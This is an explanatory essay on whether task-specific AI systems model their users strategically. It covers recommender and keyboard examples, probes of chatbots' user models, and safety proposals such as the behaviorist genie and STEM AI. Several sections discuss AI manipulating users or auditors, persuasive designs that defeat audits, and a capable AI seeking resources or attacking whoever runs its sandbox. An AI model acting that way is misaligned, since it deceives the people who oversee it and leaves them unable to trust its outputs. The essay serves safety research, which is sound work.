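# Whether task-specific AI systems model their human users strategically

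## What it means for a system to model its user

A task-specific AI system does one job, such as setting prices for a shop, recommending videos, playing chess or completing sentences, even if its engineers built it from more general knowledge. Most of these jobs involve people, and it is often unclear how much information about those people the job requires. A chess program can win without any information about its opponent, but a program that haggles over a price probably needs some estimate of what the other side will pay to do well.

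The user of such a system is any person whose behaviour it responds to or affects, including opponents and partners in games as well as customers. A user model is information in the system that predicts what a user will do. It may sit in an identifiable component or be implicit in the system's behaviour. A user model is strategic if it predicts how the user will react to the system's own outputs and that prediction helps determine which outputs the system gives.

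The main reason to care about the difference is manipulation. To steer people, a system needs some way of telling how its outputs affect them, and a strategic user model provides one. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that a recommender system trained to pursue a reward aggressively can change its viewers' preferences even if nobody designed it to. Some researchers would therefore keep knowledge of people out of certain systems, which may make those systems easier to trust but also less useful. In *Position*, a paper on how to test language models, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) expect people to welcome a system that adapts to them when the two are mostly collaborating, and to resent one that exploits them when their interests conflict.

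### Four kinds of keyboard

The simplest phone keyboard that suggests words completes the typed letters from a fixed dictionary, in alphabetical order. The letters are an input, like the board position in a chess program, and the keyboard has no information about what anyone tends to write.

Real keyboards use statistics about users in general. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google keyboard model that learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones. The model estimates $P(w \mid c)$, the probability that the next word is $w$ given the words so far, $c$. It predicted about one word in six correctly, a mean accuracy of 0.166.

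A third keyboard predicts this user. Wang and colleagues went on training a copy of the model on each phone, with that one person's typing, and tested the copy on text it had not trained on. Mean accuracy rose to 0.19, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. The people whose writing the general model predicted worst gained the most. The estimate is now $P(w \mid c, u)$, where $u$ stands for the individual's past writing. The step from the second keyboard to the third only narrows the group of people whom the model describes. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, builds this into his definition: a machine theory of mind learns to map a class of agents, which may have a single member, to a model that yields insights about them. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and will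 do.)

All three keyboards at most guess what the writer was going to type anyway. Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017), in *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases*, aimed instead for suggestions that writers would accept. At the start of a restaurant review, "I love this place" is a likely phrase, but a writer may prefer something more enthusiastic that had not come to mind. In one of their examples, the user accepted a phrase that the language model rated about 1,000 times less likely than the one beside it. They showed almost 30,000 suggestions to 74 paid reviewers, logged which ones the reviewers accepted, and fitted a new system to make $E[R \mid c, s]$ large, where $R$ is the number of words accepted, $c$ is the context and $s$ is the suggestion shown. From the logs, they estimated that writers would accept more from the new system than from the predictive one, but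 they did not test the new system on new writers.

Only this fourth keyboard is strategic, because its prediction depends on its own output, the $s$ behind the bar. It doesn't need information about any particular person. Arnold and colleagues assumed that all writers have the same preferences, so their system is strategic towards people in general, while the personal keyboard of Wang and colleagues is not strategic. One app can also combine these kinds of model. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's keyboard as having one model that predicts the next word and others that decide when to show search suggestions and how to rank them. A model that learns from clicks on what it displayed is already learning how people react to its output, whereas a model that learns from typed words learns what people write.

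A system's influence on its user does not prove that the system is strategic. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes experiments in which people wrote markedly more positive reviews with a positively skewed model, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites evidence that biased suggestions also shift writers' later attitudes. A keyboard that had simply learned from mostly positive text would have the same effects without predicting them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) notes that suggestions are also associated with shorter and more predictable texts. A purely predictive keyboard could therefore become more accurate partly because its users have become easier to predict.

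### Explicit models and implicit ones

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a post from the code editor company Cursor, describes a small formula that an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot, a rival product that suggests the next lines of a program. The formula turned 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user took the last suggestion, into a score. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. If the score estimated the chance that the user would accept a suggestion, which is Jain's best guess, the formula was an explicit user model that an engineer could read or delete.

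Cursor left out the separate predictor and trained the suggestion model itself on acceptances and rejections. In the company's simplified example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. A system that maximises this reward speaks up only above that threshold, so its behaviour has to carry information about which side of the threshold $p$ lies on. Jain presumes that the network represents this internally and leaves the matter to the training procedure. By Cursor's own figures the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

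It is hard to tell whether a trained system contains an implicit model of its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) trained probes (simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input) on a chatbot to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the wording of the same conversations, with no chatbot involved, predicts those attributes almost as well. For age, both methods were right 98% of the time. The probe scores therefore can't establish whether the chatbot has a user model.

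Intervening on a model's activations gives better evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extracted a compact description of the user from a language model's activations, altered it and wrote it back. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, against 13% for a random change of the same size. It also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Changing the user's inferred intent also changed whether the model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same. So these models hold information about who the user is, and that information affects their output. A strategic user model would also have to predict how the user will react.

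Riemer and colleagues think the distinction between explicit and implicit models of others has no practical consequence, because a system without an explicit model can in principle produce any behaviour that a system with one can. That is fair if only performance matters, but the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to inspect the model or remove it. Theorems about when competent behaviour implies a model of the environment bear on whether removal is possible.

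### Predicting well and responding well

A system can predict a person accurately and make no use of the prediction. Riemer and colleagues call accurate prediction of others literal theory of mind, and measure it by the distance between predicted and actual behaviour. Functional theory of mind is adapting well to the other's behaviour. They measure it by regret, the reward that the best possible response would have earned over $T$ rounds minus the reward the system did earn:

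$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t).$$

In their simple test case, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time but still had a regret of 0.97 per round, about the same as choosing at random. A simple table-based learning program had a regret of 0.083. Even with the opponent's actual next move in its prompt, Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.238 per round. The reverse also happens. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played these opponents nearly perfectly (regret 0.074) while predicting only 64% of their moves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the distinction as a "knowing-doing gap".

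Those are old models, and newer ones play better, but better play is poor evidence of a user model. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a hide-and-seek game in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice between two actions and the hider wins by avoiding it. The opponents were programs, so the researchers could compute the true probability of each move. Further training on recorded play raised the payoffs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles against one of the more sophisticated opponents. On six recorded games, its forecasts of the opponent's moves still had more than twice the squared error of always guessing one half. The best action is the same for every forecast above one half, so a model can act correctly even when its probabilities are far off.

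The much stronger GPT-5.4 shows a related gap. When Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent actually expected it to do next, the share of its choices that matched the best one rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. When it had to infer that expectation from the history of play, it did worse than a constant guess. The samples are small and the game has only two actions, but the results suggest that the main weakness in a strategic user model may now be inferring what the user thinks, rather than acting on that inference.

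### Some terms from games and training

A policy is a rule that turns what a system has observed into its next action, such as a keyboard's rule for turning typed words into suggestions. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and reward. For example, Cursor's model varies its suggestions, and training makes the kind that users accept more frequent. In self-play, the system trains against copies of itself, as when a chess program plays itself millions of times. No human takes part, so any model of the opponent that the program learns is a model of the program itself.

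A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given policy of the other player. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. In a zero-sum game, such as rock, paper, scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. This is not true of a keyboard and its writer. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In rock, paper, scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent, so a system can play it without a model of its user. But the system gives up the chance to exploit weaknesses. Against the player who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, while playing paper would win every round.

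In a repeated game the same players meet again and can base their choices on what happened before, like two petrol stations that reset their prices every morning. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps for each round of delay, so a payoff $r$ that arrives $t$ rounds from now is worth $\delta^t r$ today. Suppose a player can give up 1 today to gain 2 in ten rounds. The later gain is worth about 0.70 today if $\delta = 0.9$, which is less than the player gives up, and about 1.20 if $\delta = 0.95$, which is more.

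In a Bayesian game, players lack some information about each other and assign probabilities to what it might be. A player's private information is called their type. In haggling, a buyer's type might be the most she would pay. Monitoring refers to how well players can observe each other's actions. It is perfect when every player observes every action, as with prices on petrol station signs, and imperfect when players get only partial or noisy evidence, as when a supplier has to guess from its own falling sales whether a rival has given secret discounts. Poker combines private information with perfect monitoring, since everyone sees the bets but nobody sees the other hands.

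### Observability and horizon, in play and in training

Observability is how much of the user's behaviour a system has access to, and the horizon is how far into the future an action's consequences count. Both terms mean something different for a player in a game than for a system in training.

For a player, observability means monitoring, or what it learns about the other player's moves before it must move again. For a system in training, it means what the training process records and can turn into inputs and rewards. These can differ a lot. In poker self-play, the training program deals both hands, but each copy of the player sees only its own. The training process can also have access to a great deal of data that never reaches the company running it. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that Google trained its keyboard's search suggestions without direct access to what people typed,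 because the learning took place on their phones and little was sent to Google's servers.

A player's horizon is the number of future rounds whose payoffs affect its choice, and the discount factor sets it. A training horizon is how far into the future an action's consequences count toward its reward, regardless of how long training lasts. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of its model and collect the next batch of data, and it could repeat this cycle for years. But if the reward for a suggestion depends only on whether the user accepts it, the training is still myopic.

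A toy model by Dean and colleagues shows how myopic training misses a recommender's later effects on its user. A viewer has an attention span $x_t$ that the recommender cannot observe, and the recommender picks a video of quality $y_t$. It observes the watch time, $x_t y_t$, and attention then changes to $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + y_t$. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. Suppose the recommender then shows a single video of quality 0.5. Watch time is 1 below its usual level in that round, 0.5 below in the next, 0.25 below in the one after, and so on. The later losses add up to another 1, so training that rewards only immediate watch time counts half of the total loss. Training with a longer horizon would count the rest too, and would give the system a reason to track the viewer's attention, which it could infer only from watch time.

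The two horizons can also differ within one system. Suppose engineers train a chess program only to guess a grandmaster's next move, scoring each guess by itself. The training is fully myopic, but the program learns to copy moves chosen by people who were thinking many moves ahead.

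## Designs meant to work without knowledge of people

Some AI safety researchers propose keeping knowledge of people out of systems far more capable than a chess program. Such a system could design a drug or a transport network while having too little information about people to deceive them.

### A genie that may not model minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made an early proposal in *Behaviorist genie*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out a series of limited commands from its user. A behaviorist genie can model physical objects and technology in any detail, but it can model minds only in ways on an approved list. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which studied behaviour and avoided discussing what happens inside the mind.

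Yudkowsky hoped that this restriction would reduce several dangers. A system without a detailed model of its programmers would have trouble manipulating them. It would also be less likely to simulate people in enough detail that the simulations were conscious and could suffer. Limits on how it modelled AI minds would make it harder for the system to improve itself and would keep it from reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.

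Yudkowsky sketched two ways to build such an AI. One is a cleanly designed AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to an approved kind of model. It must reliably detect every case in which it is modelling a human, including when it models something that humans only partly affect. Many things fit that description, such as electricity demand, which depends on when people cook dinner. The design also needs what he calls a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a computation is not a conscious being. The test must have no loopholes but still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work.

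The other way is to use only known algorithms, rule out self-improvement, and limit the system's capabilities by hand so that it is bad at modelling humans. Human monitors would approve each new subject before the system could work on it, and would never approve the psychology of its programmers. This takes constant vigilance, because somebody would have to check every request to open a new subject involving humans, even if the system made one every second. The engineers would also have to stop the system from creating a second system that models humans without supervision.

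Neither route necessarily excludes a strategic user model. The strategic keyboard that Arnold and colleagues built needed only a record of which phrases writers had accepted, with nothing about anyone's beliefs or feelings, which is consistent with Skinner's behaviorism. If the approved list contained models of that kind, the genie could still choose its outputs by how people would react to them. Whether the design prevents this depends largely on what goes on the list, which Yudkowsky left open.

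Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on Arbital that the idea was unlikely enough to matter that it didn't yet deserve much thought. He said he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of efficiency for safety. He thought this would happen only if the world were extremely well coordinated, or run by a well-coordinated group, and all the reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He wrote that if developers could more or less control an AI until it started to think about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

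Christiano's second point is a convincing objection to relying on ignorance of people to restrain a system that would manipulate them if it could. But such ignorance could also serve the more modest purpose of making a system's work easier to check.

### Independent audits and bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made that case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" mostly to mean models of how people evaluate things, such as an accurate predictor of whether people will approve of an outcome. What people approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection, and a system that optimises hard for approval may find the cases where it does.

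Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident that it is safe, but not certain. They run it on data from made-up cities, then on stranger made-up cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to use it for the real city should depend on whether the AI was modelling humans. A design that looks good to the developers probably does so because it is good, unless the AI was modelling humans, in which case the design may look good because the AI found out what convinces them.

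Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The probability that an approved design is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{approved})}.$$

Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and the auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then an approved design is good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If another AI with the same share of good designs makes its bad ones so persuasive that the auditors approve 80% of them, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. That is barely above the 50% expected without an audit, so the audit is nearly worthless even though the auditors are as careful as before.

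Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to exams, where a score is better evidence of what a student has learned if the student studied the subject rather than past exams. They concede that leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove the problem, because developers who reject a bad design, fix the system and try again are also selecting for systems whose flaws they can't see. But this happens once per round of debugging, while a system that models its auditors can select for persuasive designs all the time.

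The argument assumes that something pushes the system to seek approval. If its training rewarded only short journey times in a simulator, an AI could hold plenty of information about its auditors without using it. Kumar and Garrabrant answer that software has bugs. A misbehaving system's behaviour still depends on the information in it, and they would rather that information were not about people. If a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, an AI meant to satisfy human preferences works against them, which is worse than a puzzle-solving AI avoiding solutions. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system predict which mistakes its overseers will make. And if a system aims to satisfy human values, outsiders who want to control it can threaten the things that people value.

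They warn that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error could turn one into the other. One commenter thought this was magical thinking, because a police department might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that the model was close to one that plans the perfect crime. The objection seems right for a small model with one output, but it is less reassuring for a system that can plan, which could put the same information to many uses.

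Kumar and Garrabrant also list difficulties with their own proposal. It isn't obvious how to use an AI that has no information about people. Even if it proves theorems superbly, somebody still has to turn those theorems into a better future. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things that people care about, and learning from people is the main way to fill the gaps. Some of the human abilities most worth copying may also be inseparable from information about human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all.

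### An AI confined to science

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training plan he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those fields. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computations, to make sure that it considers nothing outside its sandbox.

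Hubinger separates two questions about safety. Outer alignment asks whether people would like a system that pursued the objective it was trained on. He expects STEM AI to fail this test in the limit, because the best possible problem-solver would probably have goals that conflict with human interests, such as acquiring resources. Inner alignment asks whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. He is more hopeful about this, because the sandbox's purpose is to keep the model away from that limit.

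But a model that considers only its sandbox could still create another model that considers things outside the sandbox. Hubinger thinks developers could prevent this by stopping the model from learning to run any optimisation process of its own, or by making sure that every such process is myopic. He expects both to be easier if the model doesn't represent humans, because a model that represents agents is more likely to become like an agent itself.

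He also asks whether developers would choose the plan. Training is competitive if a leading team can do it without losing its lead, and for STEM AI this depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language problems. The finished AI is competitive if it does the jobs people want advanced AI for. An AI that cured major diseases could be worth more than any other kind, but it couldn't negotiate or run a company.

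Unlike Hubinger's other 10 proposals, STEM AI would also be no use for research on aligning other AI systems, which he considers especially important, because that research requires thinking about humans. STEM AI might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making it any safer. He suggests using it on problems such as whole-brain emulation, which might help with alignment indirectly, but he is unsure whether that would work.

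### Whether the task or the feedback matters more

Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated these ideas in a conversation published in August 2021. They agreed that some tasks need much less information about humans than others, and that an AI with a lot of this information is harder to oversee. They initially disagreed about where the information comes from.

Shah thought that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task. An AI for sales would learn a lot about them and an AI for physics would learn little, however developers trained it. His test case was iterated amplification, the method that underlies several of Hubinger's other proposals. In its basic form, a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Shah thought developers could use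 this method to build an excellent physics AI that knew little about people.

Garrabrant replied that the people in the loop supply physics but also oversee how the system reasons, and their judgements reveal a great deal about them even when the subject is differential equations. Shah agreed and generalized the point. Feedback on results can be largely independent of humans, as when a developer compares a predicted measurement with the real one. Feedback on process means judging the steps, such as whether an argument is clear or which shortcut is acceptable. Every known standard for this depends on human judgement, so a system that learns to satisfy the judges also learns about them.

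Shah said he hadn't appreciated this point before the conversation. He guessed that feedback on process might multiply the information about humans in a physics AI by ten, a number he admitted making up, but would add only about 1% for an AI in sales or marketing, which has to learn about people anyway. In his view, then, how much an AI learns about people still depends mainly on its task, and the type of feedback matters most when the task itself involves few people.

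Feedback on results contains information about people whenever a person determines the result. When Cursor rewards a code suggestion because a programmer accepted it, the result is a human reaction, as it is when a panel approves a transit design. A system trained on such results learns about people even if nobody comments on its reasoning.

Garrabrant had said that he wanted to know whether an AI could do superhuman scientific work without humans. Shah answered that it almost certainly could, because AlphaFold already did. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and trained it on known sequences and measured structures. A model of its users wouldn't help with this task, because a protein's shape is determined by nature, measured in laboratories, and unaffected by what the program predicts.

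But Shah did not think the example would generalise. He would have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from people. Developers might have to run something like evolution to discover general reasoning from scratch, and learning it from humans seemed so much easier that he expected that approach to prevail in most cases.

Garrabrant thought that an AI that discovered reasoning for itself might reason in alien ways that nobody understands. An AI that learned under human oversight would also be hard to check, because its internal reasoning may look much the same whether it models humans to help them or to manipulate them. He thought that with 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell an AI that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people, but he had no hope that they could tell helpful reasoning about people from manipulative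 reasoning. He had come to mean this when he said that modelling and manipulation are close, and it is a better argument than the one about design space. It holds even if a harmless model would never turn into a manipulator by accident, as long as inspectors can enforce "no human models" more easily than "no manipulative use of human models".

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but he worried about what happens as systems become more capable. An AI only somewhat smarter than people would probably fail to deceive them if it knew nothing about them. A far more capable AI with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, and it could learn about people quickly.

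An audience member raised the related concern that an AI with no facts about humans might still reason about agents in general, and so attack whoever runs its sandbox. Garrabrant agreed that this was worrying, though less so than human models, and Shah said that developers following this plan should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. That would make the restriction much more severe, since it would presumably rule out game theory and much of economics.

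Shah and Garrabrant did not reach agreement. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant saw only a small chance of saving the world with an AI that doesn't model humans. He wanted people to work on it anyway, because the two approaches fail in different ways and he wasn't satisfied with either.

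### Tasks and data leak information about their makers

A common objection is that no AI can be free of human information, because humans choose its tasks, write its data and design its hardware. Some commenters on *Thoughts on Human Models* thought that developers were more likely to have overlooked the human patterns in such a system than to have removed them. Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded part of this, writing that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, particularly if the designers tuned the puzzles to stand in for human problems.

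They reply that the amount matters. An AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In the conversation with Shah, Garrabrant added that he was not too worried about information that enters a system merely because humans inspired its design. He accepted that such leaks would matter in the limit, but thought a system might become very useful before they did.

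Garrabrant also denied that any shared information at all should count as a human model. Mutual information, the usual measure, is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. It is positive whenever $Y$ gives any clue to $X$. AlphaFold's training data would fail such a test, because the proteins with measured structures are partly the ones that biologists found interesting. But that is no help in predicting what a biologist will do on seeing the program's output. Garrabrant thought that a proper test might need a concept that nobody had invented yet.

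The reply works for AlphaFold but not for the transit example. When a city opens a new line, people change their routes, and some move house. A good design has to anticipate this, so the AI needs to predict how passengers will react to its output, which means it needs a strategic user model. The audit argument depends on the AI having no model of the auditors. It would be difficult to model passengers without also modeling the auditors, since they are presumably passengers too.

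### A narrow task with broad knowledge

These proposals assume that a system for a technical task will learn mainly from technical data, which is often false in current practice. Much advanced mathematics and science now comes from general models that learned from human text before developers tuned them for harder problems. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

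A system's task, however narrow, is poor evidence of what the system has learned. A model that only proves theorems may have trained on novels, advice columns and arguments between strangers. Researchers have found that language models hold information about their users, and tuning on mathematics would not necessarily remove it. Garrabrant and Shah argued about the task and the feedback, but for these systems the pretraining text matters at least as much as either.

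Many specialised scientific models still learn from molecular or physical data, as AlphaFold did, so the idea behind STEM AI survives in individual tools. Developers have mostly built general reasoning out of human text, as Shah expected. Building it the STEM AI way may still be possible, but few people have had a reason to try that at scale because using human text is easier and works so well.

The same manuscripts show another way to get an independent audit, since many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A persuasive style has no effect on the checker, so a correct Lean proof is good evidence no matter how much information about people the model holds. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. They also have to judge the results that lack formal proofs, which OpenAI warned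 could contain errors. Most tasks, including transit design, have no such checker.

### Keeping a language model ignorant of a subject

If general models learn about people from text, developers could try to remove the relevant text before training. Experiments on other subjects show that such filtering can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning facts related to biological weapons, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for the dangerous facts. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training.

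O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data scored about as well as chance on the biothreat questions. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They still resisted relearning the missing subject after 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens about it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

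Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a finer filter that removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at neighbouring subjects such as biology. One reason for working at this level was an old observation that GPT-2, an early language model, had picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

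The models ranged in size up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging, though 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

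Published attempts to filter out human psychology in the same way are hard to find, though some may exist. This would probably be harder than filtering out medicine, which has its own vocabulary and journals. Developers could remove psychology textbooks and the names of cognitive biases, but every novel and most emails also contain evidence about how people react to things. If a few French phrases were enough to teach GPT-2 some French, a filter for human behaviour would have to be extremely thorough, and the remaining data might closely resemble the training data for STEM AI.

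O'Brien and colleagues offer another reason for doubt. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that don't depend on precise facts. The ability to guess how someone will take a remark seems closer to a general tendency, because it doesn't depend on any particular fact and the evidence a model could learn it from is everywhere.

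Filtering on that scale would also discard useful training data. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters meant to improve the quality of training text, rather than to remove a subject. He found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data, and that with enough computation, not filtering at all works best. If even low-quality text is useful, developers would lose a lot by discarding most of what people have written about each other.

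Training a finished model to avoid the subject of people is cheaper than building one without that knowledge, but it isn't a substitute. Safety training discourages models from claiming to be conscious or to have emotions. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) examines whether this also weakens their ability to work out what others think, and concludes that a model can stop attributing a mind to itself and still retain that ability.

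Even a perfect filter would affect only what the model learns from its original training text. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer into the prompt, their filtered models used it and did well on the biothreat questions. In a system that deals with people, the user's own behaviour can provide information as that passage did, and many systems observe it all day. Later training on users' responses can also supply the knowledge that was filtered out. A popular app could collect as many responses in minutes as Arnold and colleagues used.

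A system is therefore most likely to remain without knowledge of people if it neither observes its users' reactions nor receives rewards that depend on them. AlphaFold nearly fits this description. An online shop's pricing program could start with no information about people, but it would begin to acquire some with its first sale.

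## What competent behaviour implies about an agent's model of its surroundings

A shop's pricing program can learn about customers from their purchases, but that doesn't show it has to learn about them to price well. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby gave a famous answer to this kind of question in their 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. If the title were literally true, any program that handled its customers well would have to be a model of them.

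The theorem is much weaker. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. That function can be trivial. For example, a shop that charges everyone $10 follows a deterministic function of its customers without modelling them.

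*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out from its choices alone how its environment responds to each action.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in this theorem has finitely many states and a finite number of actions, at least two. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. In a shop, $s$ could be a customer looking at a jacket, $a$ the offer of a discount and $s'$ the customer buying the jacket. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change over time (stationarity).

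Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error, which is enough to simulate the environment. If the environment contains a user, the world model includes a model of the user that predicts how they react to the agent's outputs.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and a goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely to work.

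The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem's only other assumption about the agent is that it never randomises, so it applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

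### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a customer who gets a discount offer buys the jacket with probability 0.3, and an investigator wants to find this number without meeting the customer. The investigator gives the agent a goal that involves making the offer 20 times and can be met in two ways: open with a red banner and then sell at most $k$ jackets, or open with a blue banner and then sell more than $k$. The banners don't affect sales and only show which alternative the agent has chosen.

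A perfect agent chooses the more likely option. The chance of at most five sales in 20 is about 42%, and the chance of at most six is about 61%. The agent therefore opens with blue when $k$ is 5 or less and with red when $k$ is 6 or more. The investigator divides 6 by 20 and gets 0.3.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With $\delta = 0.4$ it could switch at 5, 6 or 7, which would give estimates of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. It couldn't switch at 4, because the probability of at most four sales is only 24%, too far below the alternative's 76%.

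For $m$ offers in general, let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ at which the agent opens with red. It opened with blue at $k^*-1$, so its failure rate implies that the probability of at least $k^*$ sales is no less than $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lands $t$ or more standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$. So $k^*$ can be at most $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations above the average number of sales, and a similar argument limits how far below it can be. The average is $mP$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$, where $P$ is short for $P_{ss'}(a)$. Dividing by $m$ gives

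$$\left|\frac{k^*}{m} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{m(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each offer adds two subgoals, one for getting into position and making it and one for the customer's response, and the opening banner adds one more. The depth is therefore $n = 2m+1$, and in terms of depth the bound is

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\hat P$ is the investigator's estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole world model.

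For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.75 at $n = 2$, 0.11 at $n = 50$ and 0.03 at $n = 500$. The bound at $n = 2$ rules nothing out, since no estimate between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 away from 0.5. Competence therefore implies very little about an agent's model when goals are short, but an agent that is competent at long goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $n = 500$, the bound is 0.10, slightly tighter than with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 50$.

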